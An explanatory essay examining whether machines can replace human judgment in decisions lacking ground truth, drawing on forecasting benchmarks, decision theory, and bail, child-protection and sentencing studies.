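# Replacing human judgment where no correct answer exists to score decisions against

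## The claim that human judgment becomes obsolete, and how decisions are scored

Machines now match or outperform people at many tasks in which the right answer eventually becomes known. A chess program wins or loses, and an election forecast can be checked against the result. Some researchers and commentators conclude from this that human judgment in general is becoming obsolete. But many decisions are never followed by a result that shows whether they were correct. A judge who passes a four-year sentence does not learn afterwards that the correct figure was three, and a legislature that raises a tax cannot look up whether it should have. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to a case, known independently of the people or machines being tested. It is usually missing for *value-laden* decisions, whose quality depends partly on which aims matter and how much, and not only on facts.

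An argument for handing a decision with no correct answer to a machine needs a *benchmark*, something to score the machine and the person against. People who have built or proposed such machines have used various substitutes for a correct answer: whether a released defendant came back to court, whether the machine agreed with judges, whether it treated like cases alike, how well a tax scored on a welfare formula the researchers had chosen, which moral advice the public preferred, and what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Some have given up on scoring and appealed to trust in a superior mind. Knowing how decisions are scored when a correct answer exists helps show what each of these approaches can support.

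### Kahneman's claim

Daniel Kahneman's *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019) puts the case for replacing human judgment about as strongly as anyone has. Kahneman was a psychologist who won a Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how people judge and choose. The text is a slightly edited version of his remarks at a September 2017 conference on the economics of AI, where speakers had kept asking whether anything would remain that only people could do. He saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do. He said of the brain that "there is no magic there" and described it as a computer made of meat, extremely efficient and extremely noisy.

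A speaker had argued the day before that "judgment", meaning the evaluation of outcomes, would stay human. Kahneman disagreed because human decisions are noisy. *Noise* is unwanted variation among decisions on the same case, as when a person responds differently to the same thing shown twice. He argued that a program that had observed someone's choices could choose better on that person's behalf than the person does, because it would be free of noise. He cited research in which clinicians predict some outcome many times and researchers fit a simple equation to each clinician's predictions, without using the actual outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does. According to the rough transcript in Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch* (2017), he thought such a program was possible "even without AI".

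Kahneman concluded from this that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Where that is impossible, he said, people should imitate an algorithm by following a fixed procedure. He closed with a story about a novelist who was planning a love triangle between two humans and a robot, and who had asked him how the robot would differ. Kahneman answered that the robot would reason better about statistics, have more emotional intelligence and be wiser. He defined wisdom as broad framing, which means not taking too narrow a view, and he thought people were narrow thinkers who would be easy to improve on.

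The clinicians in the studies were predicting something that later happened, so researchers could check the equation against the outcome. The wider claim that human judgment becomes obsolete has no such check. A program that reproduces someone's choices among jobs or candidates without the variation is more consistent than the person. Whether its choices are better depends on whether the variation was error or a response to something the program had no record of, such as a change of mind. Removing the variation also does not change *bias*, which is the gap between the average decision and the correct one. The broad view associated with wisdom brings more considerations into a decision, but somebody still has to weigh them against one another.

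People often give the displacement argument, the argument that a machine should or will take over a decision that people now make, in a more general form:

1. Machines predict better than people, or soon will.
2. Deciding well is predicting well.
3. So machines will decide better than people everywhere.
4. So human judgment has no remaining use.

Kahneman did not need the second premise, because he treated evaluation as separate from prediction and argued that machines would do both. This makes his position harder to answer than the numbered one. His advice to replace people whenever possible applies to one task at a time, and anyone can test it by comparing an algorithm with the people who do that task now. His closing remark, that there is not very much people can do that a computer will not eventually do, is a universal claim. Successes on individual tasks establish it only if the untested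 tasks resemble the tested ones, and researchers mostly test tasks that have ground truth, because those are the tasks they know how to score.

Line 4 is also a stronger claim than line 3. A person whose decisions are slightly worse than a machine's on average may still catch its occasional blunders, or may be legally responsible for the decision.

### Forecasting, where the answers arrive

Forecasting provides good evidence for the first premise. A forecaster assigns a probability to a precisely worded event and receives a score once the outcome is known. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Forecasters do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. People who disagree about other things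 can accept the rule because it measures only how close a forecast came to what happened.

The human benchmark is a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on ForecastBench, the institute's public leaderboard. The top system came from a company called Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. None of these figures is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove that the AI systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, let alone more accurate.

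Some of the institute's other results look better for AI. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. In preliminary results on questions generated from data series such as stock prices, 17 systems ranked above that median. But the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the institute preferred the word "parity". It had also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from those.

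Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, pressed that last point in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objected that the people in the 2024 sample had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts together. It also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices, because one earlier model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In August, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price that came with the question. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either, so the finding weakens the human score as a benchmark as well as the machines' scores.

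Newer results come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Each season it recruits ten professional forecasters to answer the same questions as the bots, so the human baseline is current. Its head-to-head score is zero when the two teams do equally well and negative when the professionals are ahead. The bots' team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, with other AIs second and fifth. The Cup is open to anyone, so the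 people in it were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions ran for four months at most.

As of December 2026, AI has reached parity with the best human forecasters on short-range questions, but nobody has clearly shown that it is better. The bots closed nearly the whole gap in little more than a year, so there is no strong reason to expect them to stop here. How much better they could get is uncertain, but Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) made some rough guesses by analogy with past advances in forecasting and chess. An AI near the limit of what is possible might, on average, give a probability between 54% and 62% to an event that will happen and that a market puts at 50%. If that is even roughly right, excellent predictors will still produce probabilities, and whoever acts on them will have to decide which mistakes to risk.

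Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, had described the division of labor a month earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). If someone asks an AI how to vote in the next presidential election, Alexander thinks it should describe what the world might look like under a Vance administration and under a Newsom administration, rather than name a candidate. It should then discuss with the voter which world is better. He allows that a recession in one and a boom in the other might be decisive. Often, though, the forecast would not settle the choice, because two voters can accept the same forecast of wages, immigration and military spending and still vote for different candidates.

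The forecasts in this example are also harder than the ones on the leaderboards. They are conditional (what happens *if* this candidate wins), and a useful one must also be causal. If a party wins because the economy is already bad, a forecast conditional on its victory will include a bad economy that the party didn't cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts there still believed they were behind top superforecasters on such questions. This gap may well close, but the voters would still disagree.

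### What a decision problem contains

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what has to be in place before anyone can call a decision good or bad. They take their definition from statistical decision theory and the economics of information. A decision problem has five parts:

- a *state*, the fact that is uncertain when the decision-maker chooses;
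- a *signal*, the information the decision-maker sees, which is correlated with the state;
- a set of *actions*;
- a *scoring rule*, which gives a number S(a, θ) for taking action a when the state turns out to be θ;
- an *optimal action*, the one with the highest expected score given the signal.

To find the optimal action, the decision-maker first uses Bayes' rule and what is known about how often signals and states occur together to calculate the probability q(θ) of each state θ given the signal. The expected score of an action a is the sum of q(θ) × S(a, θ) over all states, and the optimal action is the one with the highest expected score. Whether an action is optimal depends on its expected score rather than its outcome, so someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided well even if it doesn't rain.

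The paper's main example is a traveler deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight would have been on time and 0.8 if it would have been late. If p is the probability of a delay, the expected score is 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p for booking and −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p for not booking. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.36, and booking is optimal only when p is lower.

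Hullman and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which the traveler loses 50 cents for either mistake, booking a late flight or passing up a punctual one. The threshold then moves to 0.5. A forecast of 40% falls between the two thresholds:

| Scoring rule | Action | Flight on time | Flight late | Expected score at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Book | 0.5 | −1 | −0.10 |
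| Unequal costs | Do not book | −0.5 | 0.8 | **0.02** |
| Equal costs | Book | 0 | −0.5 | **−0.20** |
| Equal costs | Do not book | −0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |

Even when a machine correctly puts the chance of delay at 40%, and no better prediction is possible, the optimal decision is to stay home under one rule and to book under the other. The second premise of the general argument is therefore false as stated. Better prediction can even accompany a worse decision. Suppose a traveler whose stakes match the unequal rule roughly guesses a 45% chance of delay. She declines the flight, for an expected score of 0.02. A machine that has the exact figure of 40%, but was set by its designers to treat both mistakes alike, books the flight and leaves her with an expected score of −0.10.

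A shared scoring rule lets researchers identify where a person's decision went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possible errors: starting from the wrong beliefs, misreading the signal, updating badly on it, and choosing the wrong action for the resulting beliefs. A machine could improve on a person by avoiding any of them. Without a shared rule, researchers can't make this diagnosis, because the person may have been competently pursuing a different aim.

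The three researchers reviewed 46 published experiments on people making decisions with help from AI. In 39 of them, the task had a ground truth and some uncertainty about it, and the experimenters in all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in the human decisions, such as relying too heavily on the AI. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the optimal decision, seven in every condition and three in some. In 25, the experimenters also analyzed responses by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. A participant who tries to avoid the more heavily penalized mistake will look irrational to a researcher who counts all mistakes equally. Most of these experiments therefore cannot show whether participants decided well or badly, which makes them weaker evidence for replacing people than they seem.

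A study can specify a scoring rule and still use the wrong one. In another of their examples, researchers study election forecasts by assigning each participant a candidate, paying 25 cents whenever that candidate wins a simulated election, and asking whether the participant would vote. Voting costs nothing and has no effect on the simulation, so neither choice is better. Hullman and colleagues fix this by charging 25 cents to vote and raising the prize to 50 cents. The optimal choice, for anyone who understands the simulation, is then never to vote, but the task no longer reflects why people vote. The value of voting in a real election differs from person to person, and in their view researchers who want to learn about those differences should describe what people do rather than grade it.

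### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use *prediction* to mean estimating the state and *judgment* to mean working out what each action is worth in each state (its payoff). In the flight example, prediction supplies the probabilities and judgment supplies the scores.

The economists' first example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. The decision would be easy if the bank knew for certain whether the transaction was fraudulent. Because it doesn't, it has to weigh the harm of turning away an honest customer against the loss from paying a thief, and working out how bad each mistake would be takes time and effort. Their second example is radiology. A machine might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1%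 chance of not being real. Someone must then judge the value of doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of those cases. The economists leave open whether that person should be the radiologist.

In the banking example, better prediction gradually makes judgment unnecessary, because everyone agrees on what to do with a known fraud. Alexander's voter, however, would still have to choose even if she had a perfect description of both administrations. In the economists' model, the payoffs already exist in the decision-maker, and thinking uncovers them. But when a decision affects many people with different aims, judgment also has to include settling which aims count and how much, and applying the answer to a particular case.

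Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can do judgment, the second half of this split, because AI at the time had no way to infer a utility function that resides in a person. This doesn't guarantee that people will keep that work. Their paper came out of the same 2017 conference, and Kahneman was probably rejecting their view of "judgment". Neither side tested whether only humans can do it. A machine might learn a person's judgment from past choices, and that judgment would then become another unknown fact to predict.

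Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason to distinguish the decisions machines will take over from those they should. In their model, a manager oversees many kinds of decision and judges each kind less well as she tries to watch more of them. She does best by concentrating on the decisions where judgment is worth most and leaving the rest to the machine's prediction, including some that her attention would have improved. Human judgment can therefore disappear from a field where no machine has outperformed it.

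### How ground truth goes missing

People describe very different kinds of decisions as having "no right answer". In some of them, the outcome is a fact that nobody observes. If a doctor decides against a biopsy, nobody may find out whether the mass was malignant, and if a bank refuses a transaction, it may never learn whether the customer was honest. The decision determines whether the outcome is seen, so the bank sees outcomes only for the transactions it approved. Better data can help in these cases because everyone agrees on what the answer would look like. For example, the bank could approve a random sample of the transactions it would normally refuse and count the frauds among them.

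In other cases the outcome is recorded, but it is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of asking an AI whether to marry someone and being told there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. Divorces are easy to count, so an AI could build an excellent track record of predicting them. But some couples stay together unhappily for decades, and others part after several good years. Predicting divorce more accurately improves the decision only to the extent that divorce reflects what the couple care about, and that extent can't be measured from divorce records.

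The remaining possibility is that people disagree about what counts as good, even when every relevant fact is on record. Two voters can live through the same four years, look at the same figures for prices, jobs and border crossings, and disagree about whether the country chose well. No experiment or better measurement will settle that disagreement. Unless one option does at least as well as the others on every aim, somebody has to choose a scoring rule before any option can be called optimal. A machine that scores best under that rule has outperformed people only by the standards of those who accept the rule.

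## Bail in New York City

Bail decisions in New York City came about as close to having an agreed scoring rule as value-laden decisions can. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The defendant has not been convicted, so detention is not supposed to be a punishment. In the years researchers have studied, state law required New York judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, while judges in most other states could also consider the risk of a new crime. Courts record whether released defendants return, so researchers can count at least some of the judges' mistakes.

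In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used these records to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen whom to jail. Theirs is the best-known argument for replacing human judgment that is based on a recorded outcome. They were more cautious than many people who cite them. They found large potential gains, but said that achieving them would require being clear about how predictions lead to decisions and about everything a judge might care about.

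### The simulated gains

The data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. After the researchers removed cases that never needed a decision about release, 758,027 remained. Judges released roughly 74% of these defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers treated each decision as either release or jail, although a judge can also set a bail amount, which only some defendants manage to pay.

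The algorithm consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has missed court before, and gives everyone in the same group the same predicted risk. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their predictions. The researchers supplied the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race or any other demographic characteristic. They then tested the predictions on cases they had not used to build the trees.

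Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

In the main simulation, the researchers ranked all defendants by predicted risk and jailed them in order, starting with the riskiest. They used "crime" to mean whatever outcome a judge is supposed to prevent, which in New York was a missed court date. When they jailed as many people as the judges had, crime fell by up to 24.7%. When they jailed only enough people to match the level of crime under the judges, they jailed up to 41.9% fewer people.

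### The outcomes nobody saw

These figures depend partly on defendants who were jailed. They couldn't miss a court date, so the records don't show whether they would have if released. As with the bank's refused transactions, the decisions being tested determine which outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Missing outcomes matter more because judges can base their decisions on things they see in the courtroom that aren't in the algorithm's data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who can tell which teenagers belong to gangs and release only those who don't. An algorithm trained on the released teenagers will then underestimate the risk of the ones in jail. If researchers assume that the jailed teenagers would have behaved like released ones with the same record, the simulation will make the algorithm look better than it is.

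Researchers can check whether a defendant returned to court only if the judge released that person. They therefore have no outcome for anyone the algorithm would release but the judge jailed. If the total number of people jailed stays the same, the algorithm releases one such person for each additional person it jails, so researchers must estimate the outcomes for half of the people whose decisions change. In the main simulation, they based these estimates on released defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

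They then checked the result in a way that avoids most of this guesswork, by using differences in leniency between judges. Which judge a defendant faced depended mostly on who was sitting that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same place saw similar mixes of defendants. The check has four steps:

1. Take the defendants whom lenient judges released. All of their outcomes are on record.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
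3. Move the riskiest to jail, on paper, until the detention rate matches that of stricter judges.
4. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and compare the total with the stricter judges' total.

Here is an invented example in which each group of judges sees 1,000 similar defendants:

| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 100 | 900 | 135 |
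| Strict judges | 200 | 800 | 108 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 50 more | 150 | 850 | 108 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 100 more | 200 | 800 | 90 |

The strict judges jail 100 more people than the lenient ones and prevent 27 missed appearances. The algorithm prevents 45 by jailing the same number. It can also match the strict judges' 108 missed appearances by jailing only 50 more people than the lenient judges do. None of these figures requires a guess about what a jailed person would have done.

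In the real data, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. At each level of strictness, the algorithm's extra detentions prevented more missed court dates than the judges' did. Stricter judges had jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants.

This is good evidence that the judges' ranking of defendants could be improved, at least if the aim is to prevent missed court dates. But the check supports a narrower conclusion than the main simulation, because in the table's last two rows lenient judges chose the first 100 people to jail, using whatever they had noticed in the courtroom, and the algorithm chose only the rest. It therefore supports adding an algorithm to a lenient judge more directly than it supports removing the judge. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at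 spotting risks that the records leave out, and it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released more people than the most lenient judges do.

### When an apparent mistake is a different aim

Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that judges may care about more than the variable the algorithm predicts, which would be a problem even if every outcome were recorded. An *omitted payoff* is an aim that the decision-maker cares about but the scoring rule leaves out.

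Suppose a judge releases a man with a 40% chance of missing court because he is the only person looking after two children. She then jails a man with a 30% chance because she fears he will attack a witness. If she is scored only on missed court dates, she ranked the two men in the wrong order, but she may have estimated both risks perfectly. New York law required her to ignore the danger to the witness, which may be a good reason to overrule her, but it doesn't show that she predicted badly. A better prediction of missed court dates would not change her mind.

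The researchers checked for the omitted payoffs they could measure. If judges had been accepting missed court dates to prevent violence, switching to the algorithm should have increased violent crime. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime. When the researchers also limited the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those jailed, most of the gain remained, so the algorithm could reduce both missed court dates and racial disparities in detention.

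In another check, similar to the studies of clinicians that Kahneman cited, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant, then replaced the judges' decisions with its predictions. This "predicted judge" had better results than the real ones. If judges had departed from their usual pattern because of important information about risk, removing the departures should have made the results worse. But "results" here still means recorded misconduct, so a judge who departs from her usual pattern out of concern for somebody's children will look erratic on this test too.

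The checks can't cover aims that can't be measured from the records. A defendant can lose a job or an apartment because of a few weeks in jail, and some judges may give that a lot of weight. Researchers could collect data on lost jobs and rerun the simulation, but they would still have to decide how many kept court dates justify one lost job.

But judges may not have a good reason every time they depart from predicted risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among white and Black defendants in New York City. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups to disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants of equal risk at different rates, which few people would defend as an aim.

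Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, tried to separate mistakes from aims by analyzing the same 758,027 decisions. He tested whether a judge's choices fit accurate beliefs about risk under any plausible weighting of the harms of jailing and releasing people. If not, the judge must be predicting badly. The test has to limit how far the weighting can vary between defendants, because otherwise almost any decision could be justified. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a share of judges, so it doesn't support the article's conclusion that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. The article also reports his caution that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, depending on the goals of the criminal justice system.

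Such prediction mistakes are unsurprising. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe these predictions as "enormously difficult for all people", including experienced judges, because people handle probabilities badly. Omitted payoffs, the goals judges weigh that an analysis leaves out, therefore can't explain all of judges' mistakes, but data on missed court dates alone aren't enough to determine how much they do explain.

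### Averaging judges with different thresholds

Judges also differ in how much risk they will accept, so comparing a machine with "the judge" can be misleading. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, make this objection to a large group of studies, including the New York one.

Researchers describe each decision-maker by two rates. For bail, the *true positive rate* is the share of defendants jailed among those who would have missed court, and the *false positive rate* is the share jailed among those who would have come back. A machine that estimates risk can produce many pairs of rates, because lowering its threshold for detention raises both. These pairs form a curve on a graph. Researchers often conclude that the machine is better when the human's pair of rates lies below this curve, since the machine could then jail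 more of the defendants who would miss court without jailing more of those who would return.

Averaging judges together can make them look worse at prediction than they are. Suppose the machine's true positive rate is always the square root of its false positive rate. Suppose also that a lenient judge has a false positive rate of 4% and a true positive rate of 20%, and a strict judge has rates of 64% and 80%. Both judges are on the machine's curve, so both predict as well as it does. Their average is a false positive rate of 34% and a true positive rate of 50%. At that false positive rate, the machine's true positive rate is 58%, so the average judge looks clearly worse than the machine, although neither judge is. This could happen even if both judges were slightly better than the machine.

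Averaging causes a loss because a court with these two judges makes more errors than a court that applies a single threshold. But the judges could remove that loss without a machine by agreeing on a threshold. They would have to decide how many unnecessary detentions to accept to prevent one absence, which is the same kind of trade-off that determined when the traveler should book a flight. Grouping judges by leniency, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem, because judges within a group still differ and a judge may apply different thresholds to different kinds of cases.

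Feng and colleagues prefer to test people one at a time. Their data come from free pre-pregnancy check-ups in China, where doctors judged which couples were at risk of an abnormal birth. The doctors differed widely in how readily they flagged couples as at risk. Among those with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The machine outperformed 46.1% of the doctors by the researchers' statistical standard. When it replaced only those doctors, the overall true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%. This supports replacing only particular doctors, and it assumes that each doctor applies one threshold to every patient.

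### A risk score tried in court

Simulations on old records can't show what happens when a judge sees a machine's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is much simpler than the New York algorithm. It uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations and recommends either a signature bond, which means release on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit.

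A single judge held the hearings over 30 months, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. The judge received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of eligible cases and decided without it in the rest. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The defendant missed court in 18% of these cases, and police arrested the defendant for a new crime in 25% and for a new violent crime in 5%.

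A false positive in this study is cash bail for somebody who would have behaved on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for somebody who then misbehaves. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves this problem for the comparison between the judge with the score and the judge without it, because the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond is about the same in both halves of the trial. Researchers don't know this share, but suppose it is 75 of every 100 defendants. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 75 with the score and 57 without it, the false positives are 15 and 18, and the difference of three would be the same for any other total.

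The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Before these results were known, a Dane County manager announced in Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that judges would receive the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

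No court let the PSA decide alone, so researchers have to estimate how it would perform without a judge. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome is on record. When the PSA recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail, the researchers calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed. Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often, with no clear advantage in avoiding false negatives. The increase in unnecessary bail was especially large for non-white defendants, even though the PSA does not use race as an input.

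The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models available in December 2026, so its result is weak evidence of what a current one would do. However, the instructions would be a problem for any model. The researchers told Llama 3 to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" and to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", but they didn't define either threshold.

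How strongly the trial favors the judge depends on the cost given to each error. In a preprint of the same study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) set the cost of a false negative at 1 and the cost of a false positive at ℓ. The total cost of a set of decisions is then

cost = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives.

Let ℓ be the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative. If a machine makes ten more false positives per 100 defendants than the judge and four fewer false negatives, it is better than the judge when ℓ is below 0.4 and worse when ℓ is above it. In the interim data, the judge was reliably better than the PSA when ℓ was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for new violent crime. Below these values the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not reliably better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

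So if the two errors are equally bad, the judge was clearly better on violent crime, but the result for missed court dates is uncertain. For someone who would accept ten unnecessary cash bails to avoid one release that ends in a violent crime, ℓ is 0.1 and the trial is inconclusive. The formula also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave if released, including people who would pay the deposit and misbehave anyway.

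The trial doesn't contradict the New York results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same detention rate. In the Dane County hearings where the judge did not see the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A stricter threshold produces more false positives even if the predictions are good. The trial therefore tested a score and a threshold together, against one judge in one county. This is good evidence against letting this tool decide with these settings, but it is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

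*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a larger field experiment, in child protection, that randomized whether teams of social workers could see a risk score while deciding which reported families to investigate. The score predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. Among the 4,681 families in the trial, access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, with no change in the overall rate of investigation. The workers did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it let them pay more attention to the family's present circumstances. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include an algorithm-only group, but Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. One likely reason is that the score measured how much danger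 a child was in, while the workers could also consider whether an investigation would help.

### Choosing between fewer detentions and fewer absences

When people agree on the outcome to measure, much of the argument for replacing judges with an algorithm doesn't depend on exactly how bad detention is compared with a missed court date. Suppose an algorithm can reduce missed court dates without jailing more people. It then has *dominance* over the judges on those two aims, meaning it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. People who disagree about how bad detention is can still agree that this is an improvement, unless they care about something else that the algorithm makes worse, which they may well do. Even if the total number jailed stays the same, the algorithm jails some people whom the judges would have released, and a count of missed court dates doesn't distinguish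 a defendant who fled the state from one who missed the bus.

The costs come back as soon as somebody has to decide how to use the improvement. The main simulation offers two options, and their consequences can be worked out roughly for 100,000 defendants from the New York release and absence rates:

| Policy | People jailed | People who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 26,000 | 11,100 |
| Algorithm, same detention | 26,000 | 8,400 |
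| Algorithm, same absences | 15,100 | 11,100 |

Both algorithmic policies dominate the judges on these two measures, but neither dominates the other. Moving from the second row to the third frees about 10,900 people and adds about 2,700 absences, or roughly four people freed for each additional absence. Someone who thinks jailing unconvicted people is a grave harm will probably accept that exchange, but someone who worries more about stalled trials may not. More accurate predictions would change the numbers but wouldn't determine which policy to choose. New York law specified the risk judges should consider, but left each judge to decide how much of it to accept.

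## Criminal sentencing

New York law told bail judges to consider one risk, that the defendant would not return to court, and court records later showed whether a released defendant had come back. No later event shows whether a sentence was right. The judge has to choose a punishment that serves several aims at once. *Sentencing by Computer* (Bagaric and Wolf, 2018) lists five that jurisdictions across the United States share: retribution, rehabilitation, protecting the community by locking offenders up (*incapacitation*), discouraging the offender from committing another crime (*specific deterrence*), and discouraging everyone else from committing crimes (*general deterrence*). Some philosophers add public condemnation, the community's statement that the crime was wrong.

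These aims can favor very different sentences for the same person. Ray, a hypothetical 24-year-old, broke into a house while the family was away and stole jewelry to pay for heroin. It was his third burglary, and a clinic has offered him a place.

| Aim | What matters | Sentence it might favor |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | The harm Ray did and how far he is to blame | 12 months in prison |
| General deterrence | How other would-be burglars react to his sentence | 3 years, if long terms put them off |
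| Incapacitation | How likely he is to burgle again while free | 5 years |
| Rehabilitation | What would help him stop | Treatment and no prison |
| Condemnation | How seriously the community takes burglary | A prison term in line with other burglaries, which the judge explains in open court |

Suppose a judge sentences Ray to 12 months, and he commits no known crime in the five years after his release. Nobody can see what he would have done after a different sentence. Researchers could estimate how sentences affect reoffending by comparing lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for bail. Those estimates would bear on incapacitation, rehabilitation and specific deterrence. They wouldn't measure general deterrence, which depends on what other people do, or show whether Ray deserved 12 months. Giving every burglar a life sentence, for example, would prevent most repeat burglaries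 even if the sentences were undeserved.

### Three criteria for replacing a judge

One argument in the ethics of punishment is that courts cannot yet use any of three criteria for deciding when an algorithm performs well enough to replace people at sentencing. It covers only the quality of the decisions, leaving aside secrecy, discrimination and cost.

American courts have used tools that predict reoffending for more than two decades. Pruss, in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, describes one called COMPAS, which compares 137 facts about a defendant with those of past reoffenders and produces a risk score from 1 to 10. Accuracy is the most obvious criterion for judging such tools, but the more accurate tool isn't always better, because false alarms and misses do different harm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 offenders will reoffend. Tool A wrongly flags 100 people who won't and misses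 100 who will, so it classifies 800 correctly. Tool B wrongly flags only 40 but misses 200, so it classifies 760 correctly. Tool B is less accurate, but it is the better tool for anyone who thinks a false alarm is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a miss.

Sentencing involves the same trade-off as bail, but the weights are harder to set. A missed reoffender may go on to steal a bicycle or kill someone. A false alarm may keep an offender in prison for extra months, and how bad that is depends partly on what the crime deserved. Many theories of punishment set an upper limit on the sentence. If Ray deserves at most 18 months, raising his sentence from 12 months to 30 because of a prediction exceeds that limit even if the prediction is correct, so a count of prediction errors would not include the harm.

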